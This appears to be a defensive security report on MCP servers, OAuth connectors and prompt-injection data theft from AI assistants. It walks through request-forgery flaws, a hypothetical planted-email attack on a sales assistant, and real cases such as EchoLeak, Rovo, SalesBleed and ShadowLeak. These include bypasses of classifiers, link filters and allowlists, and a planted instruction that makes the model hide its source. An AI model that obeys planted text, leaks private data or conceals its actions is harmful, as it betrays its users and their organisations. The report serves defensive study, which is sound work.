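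Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases let the caller supply a path, the part of a web address that follows the site's name. Google's code cleaned this input, according to *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. But the component that sent the requests followed redirects, which are replies that send the requester to another address, without checking the final destination. A request with a crafted path could therefore start at a permitted site and be redirected to an internal system. The flaw has a severity score of 8.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and credited Mohiuddin.

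JPMorgan Chase published a server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetched content. One checked the site's domain against an allowlist of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's address, so the flaw did not come from AWS. Mohiuddin says that the flaw was of medium severity and that JPMorgan confirmed and fixed it.

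The vector-database company Weaviate had a module for Google's services that could send requests to other hosts. Weaviate now restricts those requests to Google's hosts. DINUM, France's interministerial digital directorate, runs the official MCP server for the country's open-data platform, and that server fetched addresses that others had supplied. The fifth organisation was the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

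A public advisory documents the Google flaw, but much of the rest of the account depends on Mohiuddin's word.

### Requests that carry a credential

Request forgery can also send a secret out of the system. Contentful, a service for managing website content, publishes an MCP server that holds an access token for the customer's account. Hatagale (2026), in *CVE-2026-53957*, explains that nearly all of the server's tools took Contentful's address from the server's settings. Two tools for exporting and importing content let the model supply the address instead, and the server attached its token to each request.

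An instruction planted in any Contentful entry the model read could therefore send the token to an attacker. The two tools were off by default, but another tool call could turn them on. Contentful's fix discards any address the model supplies.

AWS (2026) reported a similar fault in its server for HealthLake, a health-data service. One argument, the marker for the next page of results, could contain a web address. The server didn't check that this address belonged to HealthLake, so it could send temporary AWS credentials elsewhere. A developer looking for dangerous arguments could easily overlook a page marker. In August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) disclosed that its server for Amazon MQ, a messaging service, could also send credentials to an attacker's address after a prompt injection.

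### Whether the cause is structural

Mohiuddin's five cases cannot establish how common the flaw is, because he was looking for it and chose where to look. Ananto and colleagues found seven request-forgery bugs in 273 servers, so at most 2.6% of the servers had one. At that rate, a researcher would expect to test about 195 servers to find five with the flaw, compared with about 17 if the rate were 30%. Mohiuddin's results are consistent with either rate because the number of servers he tested without finding the flaw is unknown.

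Larger samples don't establish the rate either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) analysed servers from six public registries. The highest figures come from industry scans, which the security company CloudSEK and the MCP threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) cite second-hand.

| Source | Servers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | Flaws of three kinds, exploited through a working agent | 106 flaws |
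| Li and Gao | 67,057 | Servers with exploitable code | 833 servers (1.2%) |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Request forgery, confirmed by running the tools | 7 flaws |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 | Reportable flaws of any kind | 68 flaws |
| Industry estimate in *MCP-38* | Not given | Request forgery | Up to 30% of servers |
| BlueRock, cited by CloudSEK | Over 7,000 | Request forgery | 36.7% of servers |

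The counts differ partly because the studies used different standards of proof. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if their agent produced a visible effect, which misses many real flaws. Ananto and colleagues probably undercounted too, because they could not properly test tools that need an outside account, and those tools often send web requests.

Mohiuddin made his prediction before the five fixes, which counts in its favour, but it was fairly likely to come true anyway. Request forgery is an old web fault and was the largest group among the application advisories that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied. Unrelated teams would probably introduce it into MCP servers even if the protocol contributed nothing. A stronger test would compare a random sample of MCP servers that fetch addresses with one of ordinary web services that do the same.

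How the flaws arose is better evidence than their number. At JPMorgan, Contentful and Apache Doris, the developers had written a suitable safeguard but had not applied it to every tool and argument. MCP standardises the format of a call, but it doesn't make a server apply its checks everywhere. The servers that Ananto and colleagues tested had about 12 tools each. If developers independently forgot a necessary check on just 2% of tools, the share of servers with at least one gap would be

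1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

Mohiuddin described another likely cause in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in June under the surname Syed. According to the draft, the application trusts the server to limit what its tools can do, while the server trusts the application to have vetted the arguments. If each relies on the other, the call runs without either side checking it.

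The five cases support the conclusion that capable teams make this mistake independently and that the protocol does not prevent it. Whether they make it more often than other web developers is still unknown. Language models clearly widen the group of possible attackers, because anyone whose text reaches the context may be able to influence the address.

### Fixed functions and typed arguments

NVIDIA recommends that the application work out what the model's output is meant to do and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions, instead of running generated code. For the sales chart, the model would choose a chart type, a product and a period, and ordinary code would draw the chart. The saleswoman would then be limited to charts that the developers had foreseen.

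This prevents the model from inventing new operations, but an attacker can still misuse the permitted ones. Contentful's export tool, for example, was permitted, and a permitted email function can send the price list to the wrong person.

Typed arguments limit what the model can pass to a function. A tool can require a whole number, a date or one item from a short list, and reject everything else. In the case where the model replaced the manipulated project number, the faulty tool extracted the value from a web address without checking that it was a number. A strict type would have stopped the attack even when the model failed to.

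But many arguments have to be strings, and a type check can't distinguish a search term from a database query or a web address. Contentful's specification listed the host address as an optional argument, so a hostile call passed the type check. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends further checks, including expected ranges and the setting in which a tool will use the value. Even these checks can pass a valid customer number that belongs to someone else's customer. If the server already has the right value, the safest choice is to remove the argument, as Contentful did.

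### Checks on the address

An allowlist can restrict which sites a page-fetching tool visits if the code compares each site's full domain. Apify, which sells web-scraping tools, checked only that an address began with the expected text. The security company Corgea pointed out that an attacker's address can begin the same way. An allowlist also doesn't check the content of permitted sites, so the tool may still return a page with planted instructions.

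A tool that has to reach any public site needs a different check. The server looks up the numerical address behind the domain name and refuses to connect if that address is internal. Three details often go wrong:

- The attacker may control the domain's records and change the answer between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. Wiz's *CVE-2026-53708* describes this gap in ContextForge, IBM's gateway for MCP servers.
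- A permitted site may redirect the request to an internal address, as in Google's case.
- The same internal address can have several spellings. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026), a server called auth-fetch-mcp blocked private addresses but missed one way of writing them.

Syed's draft requires checking the address at the moment of connection and again after every redirect. Developers still find this hard to get right. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported a critical request-forgery flaw in mcp-fetch-server, in the two functions that validate addresses.

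Even a perfect check of this kind blocks only internal destinations. It would not have protected Contentful's token, because an attacker can collect it at a public address.

### Sandboxes

Ananto and colleagues ran their tests in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can use. This precaution was justified because one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started new processes without limit.

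The NSA recommends isolating each tool and sending outbound traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses. Syed's draft calls for network limits that don't depend on the application's own checks. *Otto Support*, a review of request-forgery cases by the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, also recommends dividing up the network. If the vendor runs its page-reading tool on a machine with no route to internal systems, a forged request cannot reach them, even when the address check fails.

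Sandboxes also have flaws. HOL's vulnerability listing includes a Python sandbox escape in IBM's ContextForge, with a severity score of 10.0.

Even a sound sandbox has to give a tool the access it needs to work. Code that draws the sales chart needs the sales figures, so malicious code in the same sandbox can falsify them or copy them into its output. The tool "find_contacts" needs a connection to the customer database and permission to read it, and an attacker would want the same access.

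## Connectors and the authority they borrow

The tool "find_contacts" can read the freezer firm's customer database because an administrator at the firm once clicked "Allow" on a login page. Every later lookup relies on that permission, no matter who makes the request. The harm a misdirected tool call can do depends on what the administrator allowed and how the connector uses that permission.

### From consent to a stored token

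MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. The sales assistant is the client, the MCP server offers the tools, and an authorisation server handles logins and issues tokens. Under the current rules from Model Context Protocol, the assistant gets access in five steps:

1. The assistant contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the location of the authorisation server and usually the scopes the assistant needs.
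2. The assistant opens a login page in the user's browser. Its request lists the scopes it wants and the MCP server it will use the token with.
3. The user logs in and consents, and the browser carries a one-time code back to the assistant.
4. The assistant trades the code for an access token. It also sends a secret it created before step 2, so a thief who intercepted only the code could not use it.
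5. The assistant stores the token and attaches it to every request. The MCP server must check that the token is still valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.

A token's audience is its intended recipient. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. One click can therefore give an application access for months.

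The user consents to an application, a scope and an audience, but not to individual requests. The assistant can therefore use the same token for the saleswoman's question and for an instruction planted in a customer's email.

An MCP server often needs a second permission. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes servers that accept tokens from AI applications and are also clients of another service, such as the customer database. Developers commonly handle that second connection by using a shared account, passing on the user's token, or exchanging it for a new one.

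### Three ways to reach the customer database

Suppose the freezer firm's database holds 1,000 customer accounts, and the saleswoman may read the 40 that belong to her team.

A connector with a shared service account uses one administrator's token for every user. If the model follows an instruction in the hospital's email to look up what a different hospital pays, the database receives a valid request from an administrator's account and returns the price, even though the saleswoman cannot open that record herself. The connector is then a confused deputy, because it uses the administrator's authority on behalf of the email's author.

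The connector could instead pass on the saleswoman's own token unchanged. The database would then apply her permissions, and the planted instruction could reach only her 40 accounts. But this design works only if the database accepts a token issued for another service, and connectors built this way often skip the audience check too. Suppose a small supplier's scheduling tool also holds a token for her from the same authorisation server. A dishonest employee of the supplier could send that token to the customer-database connector. The connector would forward it, and the database would return her 40 accounts to the employee.

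With token exchange, the connector first checks that the saleswoman's token has the right audience, so it rejects the one from the scheduling tool. It then asks an authorisation server for a new token, valid only for her, only at the customer database and only for reading. If Pₐ is everything the administrator may do, Pᵤ everything the user may do, and S the scope, the shared account allows

Pₐ ∩ S

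while the exchanged token allows

Pᵤ ∩ S

Instructions in the planted email can still make the assistant read her 40 accounts, because it needs access to them to answer her own questions. The assistant cannot read the other 960 or change anything.

MCP's rules forbid passing tokens on, but some developers object. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, a discussion on GitLab, argues that the services behind MCP servers rarely support delegation, that shared accounts are a problem in multi-tenant systems, and that a full authorisation server is too complex to build. It also argues that passing the token on preserves a record of which user did what. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that this makes such records less reliable. Both have a point, because a forwarded token can identify the user without identifying the software that sent it. If the freezer firm investigated a leak,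 its logs might show the saleswoman's name but not whether the request came from the sales assistant or the scheduling tool.

*ADR-005*, a design document for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing system Nextcloud, describes the server's practice of passing tokens on to Nextcloud as a critical vulnerability. By default, the planned fix uses tokens that list both services as audiences, with token exchange as an option. The default is easier to set up, but an attacker who stole such a token from the MCP server could also use it at Nextcloud.

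### A consent page that never appears

*Security Best Practices* describes another confused deputy, in the login itself. A connector that serves many AI applications may have a single fixed identity at the customer database's authorisation server. When the saleswoman first approves the connector, that server stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

An attacker registers their own application with the connector and sends a link to a user who has already approved the connector. If she clicks it, the authorisation server recognises the connector and the cookie from her earlier approval, and skips the consent page. The connector then sends a code to the attacker's application, which can use the connector in her name.

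To prevent this, the connector has to show the saleswoman its own consent page before it sends her to the database's login. The page must give the application's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the code. She would then at least see an unfamiliar name.

### How MCP's rules changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no authorisation framework, so developers chose their own methods. The March 2025 revision added one, and the changelogs record further changes in each later revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

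| Revision | Main changes to authorisation | What older software may lack |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Any standard way to log in |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become recipients of tokens, and clients must specify each token's audience | Tokens that work at only one server |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for extra scopes as they need them, and have a new way to identify themselves | A way to start with few permissions |
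| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server a reply came from and keep each one's credentials separate | Protection against mixing up authorisation servers |

Before June 2025, an MCP server could be responsible for logging users in and issuing tokens. Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at the login company Okta, explained that a separate authorisation server now does both. According to the June changelog from Model Context Protocol, the audience rule is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

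The two latest revisions also changed how applications register. Many authorisation servers let any application sign up automatically, which is convenient when operators can't know every AI application in advance. The November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol recommended that applications instead identify themselves with a web address where they publish their details. The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, though it will keep working for at least a year. All 119 servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* supported automatic registration, but the study focused on servers that did, so this doesn't show how common it is.

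The July check on authorisation servers addresses a problem that grows with the number of connectors. An assistant with ten connectors may deal with ten authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code issued by an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this attack is more prevalent in MCP because a single client typically uses many servers. The protocol's changelog requires the client to compare the issuer's identity in each reply with the one it recorded, but only if the reply includes an identity, which authorisation servers don't yet have to provide. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) advises companies to adopt the check before it becomes mandatory, although clients must already perform it whenever the identity is present.

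The July revision also removed sessions, which had tied a series of requests together. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished order, now gives the model a short identifier, called a handle, to include in later calls. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that an attacker who reads a handle in the conversation has a valid credential. That is true only of servers that break MCP's rule against treating a handle as proof of identity. A developer whose old server relied on sessions could easily make this mistake while updating it.

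None of these revisions made authorisation compulsory. A server with no login can comply with MCP, and SiliconANGLE reported in *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) that the security company Bitsight found about 1,000 such servers on the public internet.

Servers that do use OAuth may still follow old rules. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that developers still commonly leave the audience out of token requests and skip the audience check on the server. Development kits can contribute. The release notes *Implementation for Spec revision 2025-06-18* describe a kit that makes the audience optional for older protocol versions.

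Many servers don't use OAuth. Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), an analysis of over 5,200 open-source servers for the security company Astrix, found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived secrets, such as API keys, the fixed codes that many services accept in place of a login. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP server security and the governance gap teams are missing* puts the share using OAuth at 8.5%. These figures don't show how many servers break MCP's rules, because under those rules servers that run on a user's own computer should read their credentials from local settings instead of using OAuth. But a fixed key has the same weakness wherever it is stored, because it usually works until someone cancels it.

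### Connectors that change after approval

Antipov's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* ("Think you know what rights you gave your AI agent?") reported in July 2026 that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks. That headline claim overstates the original study, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*.

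PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found changes in 931 of them (37%). This total includes many kinds of changes.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 |
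| Connectors that changed the address they communicate with | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content | 21 |

The 86 new scopes were requested by at most 86 connectors, or 3.4% of all connectors. The true share is probably lower because some connectors added several scopes. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added 8. If the total includes all of these, these three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new scopes, and at most 32 connectors (1.3%) requested any.

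New tools can expand what a connector does even when its scopes stay the same. Suppose an email connector offers only a search tool, but its scope also permits deleting messages. If the developer later added a deletion tool, it could work with tokens users had already granted, without requiring them to consent again. In the study, Google Drive's connector went from 35 tools to 47, and the number marked as destructive rose from 9 to 16.

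The 37% is a rough estimate. The two directories listed 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so the sample of 2,517 probably includes many that appeared partway through and had less time to change. PromptArmor doesn't explain how it detected changes, and it sells a service that monitors connectors. Its examples still show that a connector can become much more powerful soon after a company approves it. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24 during the study.

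A connector may also send data further than its users expect. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to use a second AI service to fulfil requests. A token's audience limits which services should accept the token, but not where those services send the data afterwards.

### The OX Security survey

OX Security analysed 15,465 MCP servers listed in three public registries. It sells an application-security platform, so it benefits if companies think their MCP servers need more oversight. Muncaster's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that the servers used 5,095 different hostnames, of which nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States and over 2% no longer led anywhere. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX also found no vetting by the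 marketplaces and some servers that ran through consumer tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet.

MCP has no concept of geographic region, so a server's location matters mainly to companies that have promised to keep data in a particular country. A server outside the United States isn't a security flaw, and a European company may prefer one.

The dead hostnames are a clearer problem. There were about 100, two per cent of the 5,095, and some of the domains were for sale. If the freezer firm's software still pointed to one, whoever bought the domain would receive its requests and any credentials attached to them. The buyer could do almost nothing with a token that worked only at the dead server, but could use an API key for the customer database to get into it.

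Counts like these are more dependable than overall risk scores. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a result the study called unreliable. Schipper's scanner gave 63% of servers its lowest risk grade.

### Narrow access and its costs

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft. If a firm took 30 days to notice a stolen credential, a thief could use a fixed API key for 720 hours but a one-hour access token for at most one. This helps a vendor that stores tokens for two hundred firms, since a single break-in could expose them all. The protection fails if the thief also gets the refresh tokens. It also does nothing against a planted instruction, because the assistant itself makes the request and renews the token as needed.

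Narrow scopes help in both cases. A read-only token cannot delete a customer record, whether a thief or the assistant uses it. But a general-purpose AI application often doesn't know which scopes a task needs. If the server's first reply lists none, then under MCP's rules, the application requests every scope the server advertises. Developers may advertise all of the server's scopes to avoid later interruptions. *Security Best Practices* lists this as a common mistake, partly because users tend to reject consent pages with too many scopes.

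A connector can instead start with permission to read and ask for more when the saleswoman first tries to change a record, so she would know why the request appeared. The drawback is the number of prompts. If the freezer firm had 50 employees who each used eight connectors, their first logins alone would require 400 approvals. Companies have told the Model Context Protocol project that repeated consent prompts are among their biggest difficulties.

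People tired of prompts may choose permanent approval, which can cover more than they intended. In a test by OX, a malicious server requested a harmless file through the coding assistant Claude Code, and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a file of secrets without another prompt. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, but a newer one would not change what the permission allows. According to OX, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour.

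Enterprise-managed authorisation, an extension to MCP that became stable in 2026, removes most of the consent prompts without requiring a shared account. An administrator at the freezer firm approves each connector once, which replaces 400 approvals with eight. When the saleswoman logs in to the firm's identity provider, the service that manages its staff accounts, the provider issues a signed statement of who she is. According to Anthropic, Claude presents this statement to the connector's authorisation server, which returns an access token without showing her a consent page. The token is issued to her, and her groups and roles determine what she can reach.

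This weakens the case for shared accounts, because the firm gets nearly the same convenience while keeping each employee's own permissions. At launch, however, Okta was the only identity provider and only seven companies' servers supported the extension, so a vendor whose customers use other products may still choose a shared account.

With central approval, employees also no longer see a request they could refuse. If the administrator approved Dropbox's connector when it had eight tools, an employee might use any of the sixteen added later before anyone has reviewed them. PromptArmor notes that Claude has permission settings for individual tools. The freezer firm could approve reading centrally, block new tools until an administrator has reviewed them, and ask employees to confirm only actions that change or send something. Employees would then see far fewer prompts, each for an action they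 could recognise.

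## How separate weaknesses join into data theft

Suppose four teams at the sales assistant's vendor each review one part. The search returns only the freezer firm's documents. The tool "find_contacts" uses a parameterised query, the connector's token is valid, and the web page displays text and images correctly. Every part passes, but an outsider without an account can still combine them to steal the firm's customer data.

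### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three capabilities that make theft easy when one AI system has all of them:

1. Access to private data.
2. Exposure to untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker could have written.
3. A way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data to the attacker.

An attacker can steal data this way only if the application can read private data, takes in text from outsiders, and can send data out. A tool that summarises public web pages may follow planted instructions, but it has nothing secret to send. An assistant that reads private files and strangers' emails with no way to send data out may give its user a wrong answer, but the email's author learns nothing. If outsiders cannot get text into the context, they cannot give the model instructions.

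Each condition comes from a feature that customers want, so a reviewer who sees only one part has little reason to object. A change elsewhere can also make an approved part dangerous. If an assistant already reads private files and outside email, a new connector that opens web pages supplies the missing condition, a way to send data out. Willison warns that MCP encourages people to mix tools in this way. Some connectors supply all three conditions on their own. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker would see them.

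He lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers demonstrated such attacks on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

### An attack on the sales assistant

A rival freezer maker wants to know what hospitals pay. It sends the firm an email that looks like a hospital's question about renewal discounts but also contains instructions for an AI model. A colleague files the email with the customer correspondence. Weeks later, the saleswoman asks about the university hospital's discount, and the search returns a chunk of the email because it is also about discounts.

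The model follows the planted instructions and calls "find_contacts" to look up other hospitals' prices, which the administrator's token can access. It answers the saleswoman's question correctly but adds an image whose address contains the prices. Her browser requests the image from the rival's server, which logs the address with the prices in it, while she sees at most a broken image.

| Step | Condition it supplies | A single change that would break the chain |
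|---|---|---|
| A colleague files the rival's email | Untrusted content | Keep outside mail out of the collection |
| The search adds the email to the context | Untrusted content | Search outside mail only in a separate run, without access to private data |
| The model follows the instructions | None, but it connects the other steps | A model that never follows planted text |
| The connector returns other hospitals' prices | Private data | No database access in any run that includes outside mail |
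| The browser loads the image | A way out | Load no images from outside addresses |

Removing the private data is harder than it looks in the table. Without "find_contacts", the rival could not get the other hospitals' prices, but the firm's pricing policy is in the same context and could still leak. Using the saleswoman's own token would limit the theft to her 40 accounts but not prevent it. Keeping out the mail would not keep out an outsider's words if a colleague's notes in the database repeat them. Blocking outside images would have almost no effect on the saleswoman, because she asked for a discount and a date, which don't need images. Willison also thinks the way out is generally the easiest condition to remove.

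The model may or may not follow the instructions. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code in auto mode, where software, rather than the user, approves most actions. Willison reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out success rates above about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can invent new ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package recommended in a project's instructions.

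### Ways out of an application

An image's address can contain any text after the server's name, including a price, and the server can record that text even if it has no picture to return. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2023 on Microsoft's Bing assistant, according to Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

A link can carry data in its address too, but normally someone has to click it to send the data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put the results into a link in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery. Some programs open links without a click. Slack, a workplace chat service, fetches a linked page to show a preview as soon as the link appears in a message.

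A tool that opens web pages can send data out without displaying anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent for users who had connected it to Gmail. A planted email led the agent to open a URL that contained data from the inbox. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the fault in August 2025.

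Name lookups are a less obvious way for data to leak. Before a program can contact a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup normally reaches a server that the domain's owner chose. If an attacker owns the domain and the model puts a price at the front of the name, the attacker can read the price from the lookup, even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site.

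### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot send out an employee's private data. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a work question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if the employee had not opened the email or clicked anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) called the technique an "LLM Scope Violation".

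Microsoft had three safeguards in the way. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, used published accounts to reconstruct how the attack passed each one:

1. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise an alternative notation for links and images, which the display software accepted.
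3. A content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from, blocked the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and the data left through that service.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee had no sign of where the trouble came from.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had to do nothing. The flaw was made public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not obtain user data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked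 on a live product.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's software, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions, then asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collected tickets and documents, added them to a web address and opened the address with its page-reading tool. The tool would open any address the model composed, without asking the user for approval.

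The attack still worked when an administrator turned off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting did not remove the tool that opens search results. Rovo also displayed images from its answers, which gave the data a second route out. A user who reopened the chat later saw ordinary ticket suggestions and no trace of the attack.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but did not reply to several follow-up messages. PromptArmor published its findings more than two months after its report, while Rovo was still vulnerable.

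The security company Varonis found another attack on Rovo, called RovoBlast, the same summer. A crafted link could put an attacker's text into a logged-in user's chat (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*). After one click, Rovo's research agent could collect company data and post it on the public web. Atlassian fixed RovoBlast, but that doesn't mean it also closed the two exits PromptArmor had reported.

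### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells a customer database and Agentforce, a platform for AI agents. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their websites, and each submission becomes a sales lead in the database. In the SalesBleed attack, a visitor submits instructions through this form, and an Agentforce agent follows them when an employee later asks it to process the lead. The agent in the demonstration could read customer accounts as well as leads.

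An earlier attack called ForcedLeak, which Noma Security reported in July 2025, used the same form. Salesforce's list of permitted image sources still included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Salesforce corrected the list and added Trusted URLs, a filter that stops agents from sending output to unapproved addresses. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* dates the fix to 8 September 2025.

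SalesBleed got past that filter. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity's researchers used name lookups to send out company names and deal sizes. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against an entire CRM"), adds that the filter mishandled some domain endings and character sequences, which let the agent return an image with data in its address. Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content after the request had already gone out.

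A second route used Slack's link previews. A third flaw let Agentforce post phishing messages in a company's Slack discussions without asking for confirmation or making clear who had started the action. The planted lead also stayed in the database, so the attack could run again each time someone asked about the lead.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the last Slack repair on 21 September. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* ("The SalesBleed vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce"), found no sign in public material of real misuse.

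### Similarities, differences and evidence of misuse

| | EchoLeak | Rovo (PromptArmor's report) | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Email from a stranger | Uploaded file | Public web form |
| Private data | Emails and files the employee could open | Jira tickets, Confluence documents and connected services | Leads and customer accounts |
| Way out | Image request through a permitted Microsoft service | Page-reading tool, or an image | Image, or a Slack preview |
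| Time from report to fix | About four months | No fix after more than two months | 11 weeks for the filter, 16 for everything |
| Known victims | None | None reported | None found |

In all three cases, the attacker needed no account at the target company, and the employee's own request set off the attack. The assistants used access that the company had given them, so there was no stolen password to detect. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, although the two attacks affected products from different companies.

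The main difference is where the data leaves from. A company can in principle block an image request in its employees' browsers, but it has much less control over a request that a vendor's tool makes from the vendor's network. Rovo's customers therefore depended on a setting that did not do what its name suggested.

News reports can make misuse seem more common than the evidence supports. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers work by security researchers, despite its headline. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classifies flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio as exploited in practice, but the entry is AI-generated and describes their discovery by the company Capsule Security.

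These attacks leave few traces, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has used them. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records.

Planted requests for data have appeared outside research. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud service returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's IP address and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The developer who noticed it sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. The messages came from the genuine service over a secure connection, so checking the sender's identity would not have kept them out of the agent's context.

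### Why closing one exit leaves others

If an application has u sources of untrusted text, p sources of private data and e ways out, the number of possible combinations is

u × p × e

Suppose the sales assistant receives text from outsiders through filed emails, database notes and web pages. It has access to private data in the document collection and the customer database, and it can send data out through images, links and its page-reading tool. An attack needs one of each, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible combinations. Blocking images still leaves twelve. To eliminate them all, the vendor has to remove all outsider text, all access to private data, or every way of sending data out.

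NVIDIA recommends allowing images only from a list of safe sites. This stops the simplest attack, but a site on the list may store or forward whatever it receives. Willison describes how the email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosted online forms, so an image request could submit stolen emails to an attacker's form. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could contact only approved sites, but one of these was Anthropic's file-storage service. Researchers got the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account there.

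For links, NVIDIA suggests showing the full address before the user visits the site, or making links inactive so the user has to copy them. A visible address helps only if the user can recognise the stolen data in it, and an attacker can encode the data to look like a random identifier. People also miss more obvious dangers. In an Anthropic study that Willison cites, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when it appeared among routine approval requests. Showing the address also doesn't stop previews from opening the link automatically.

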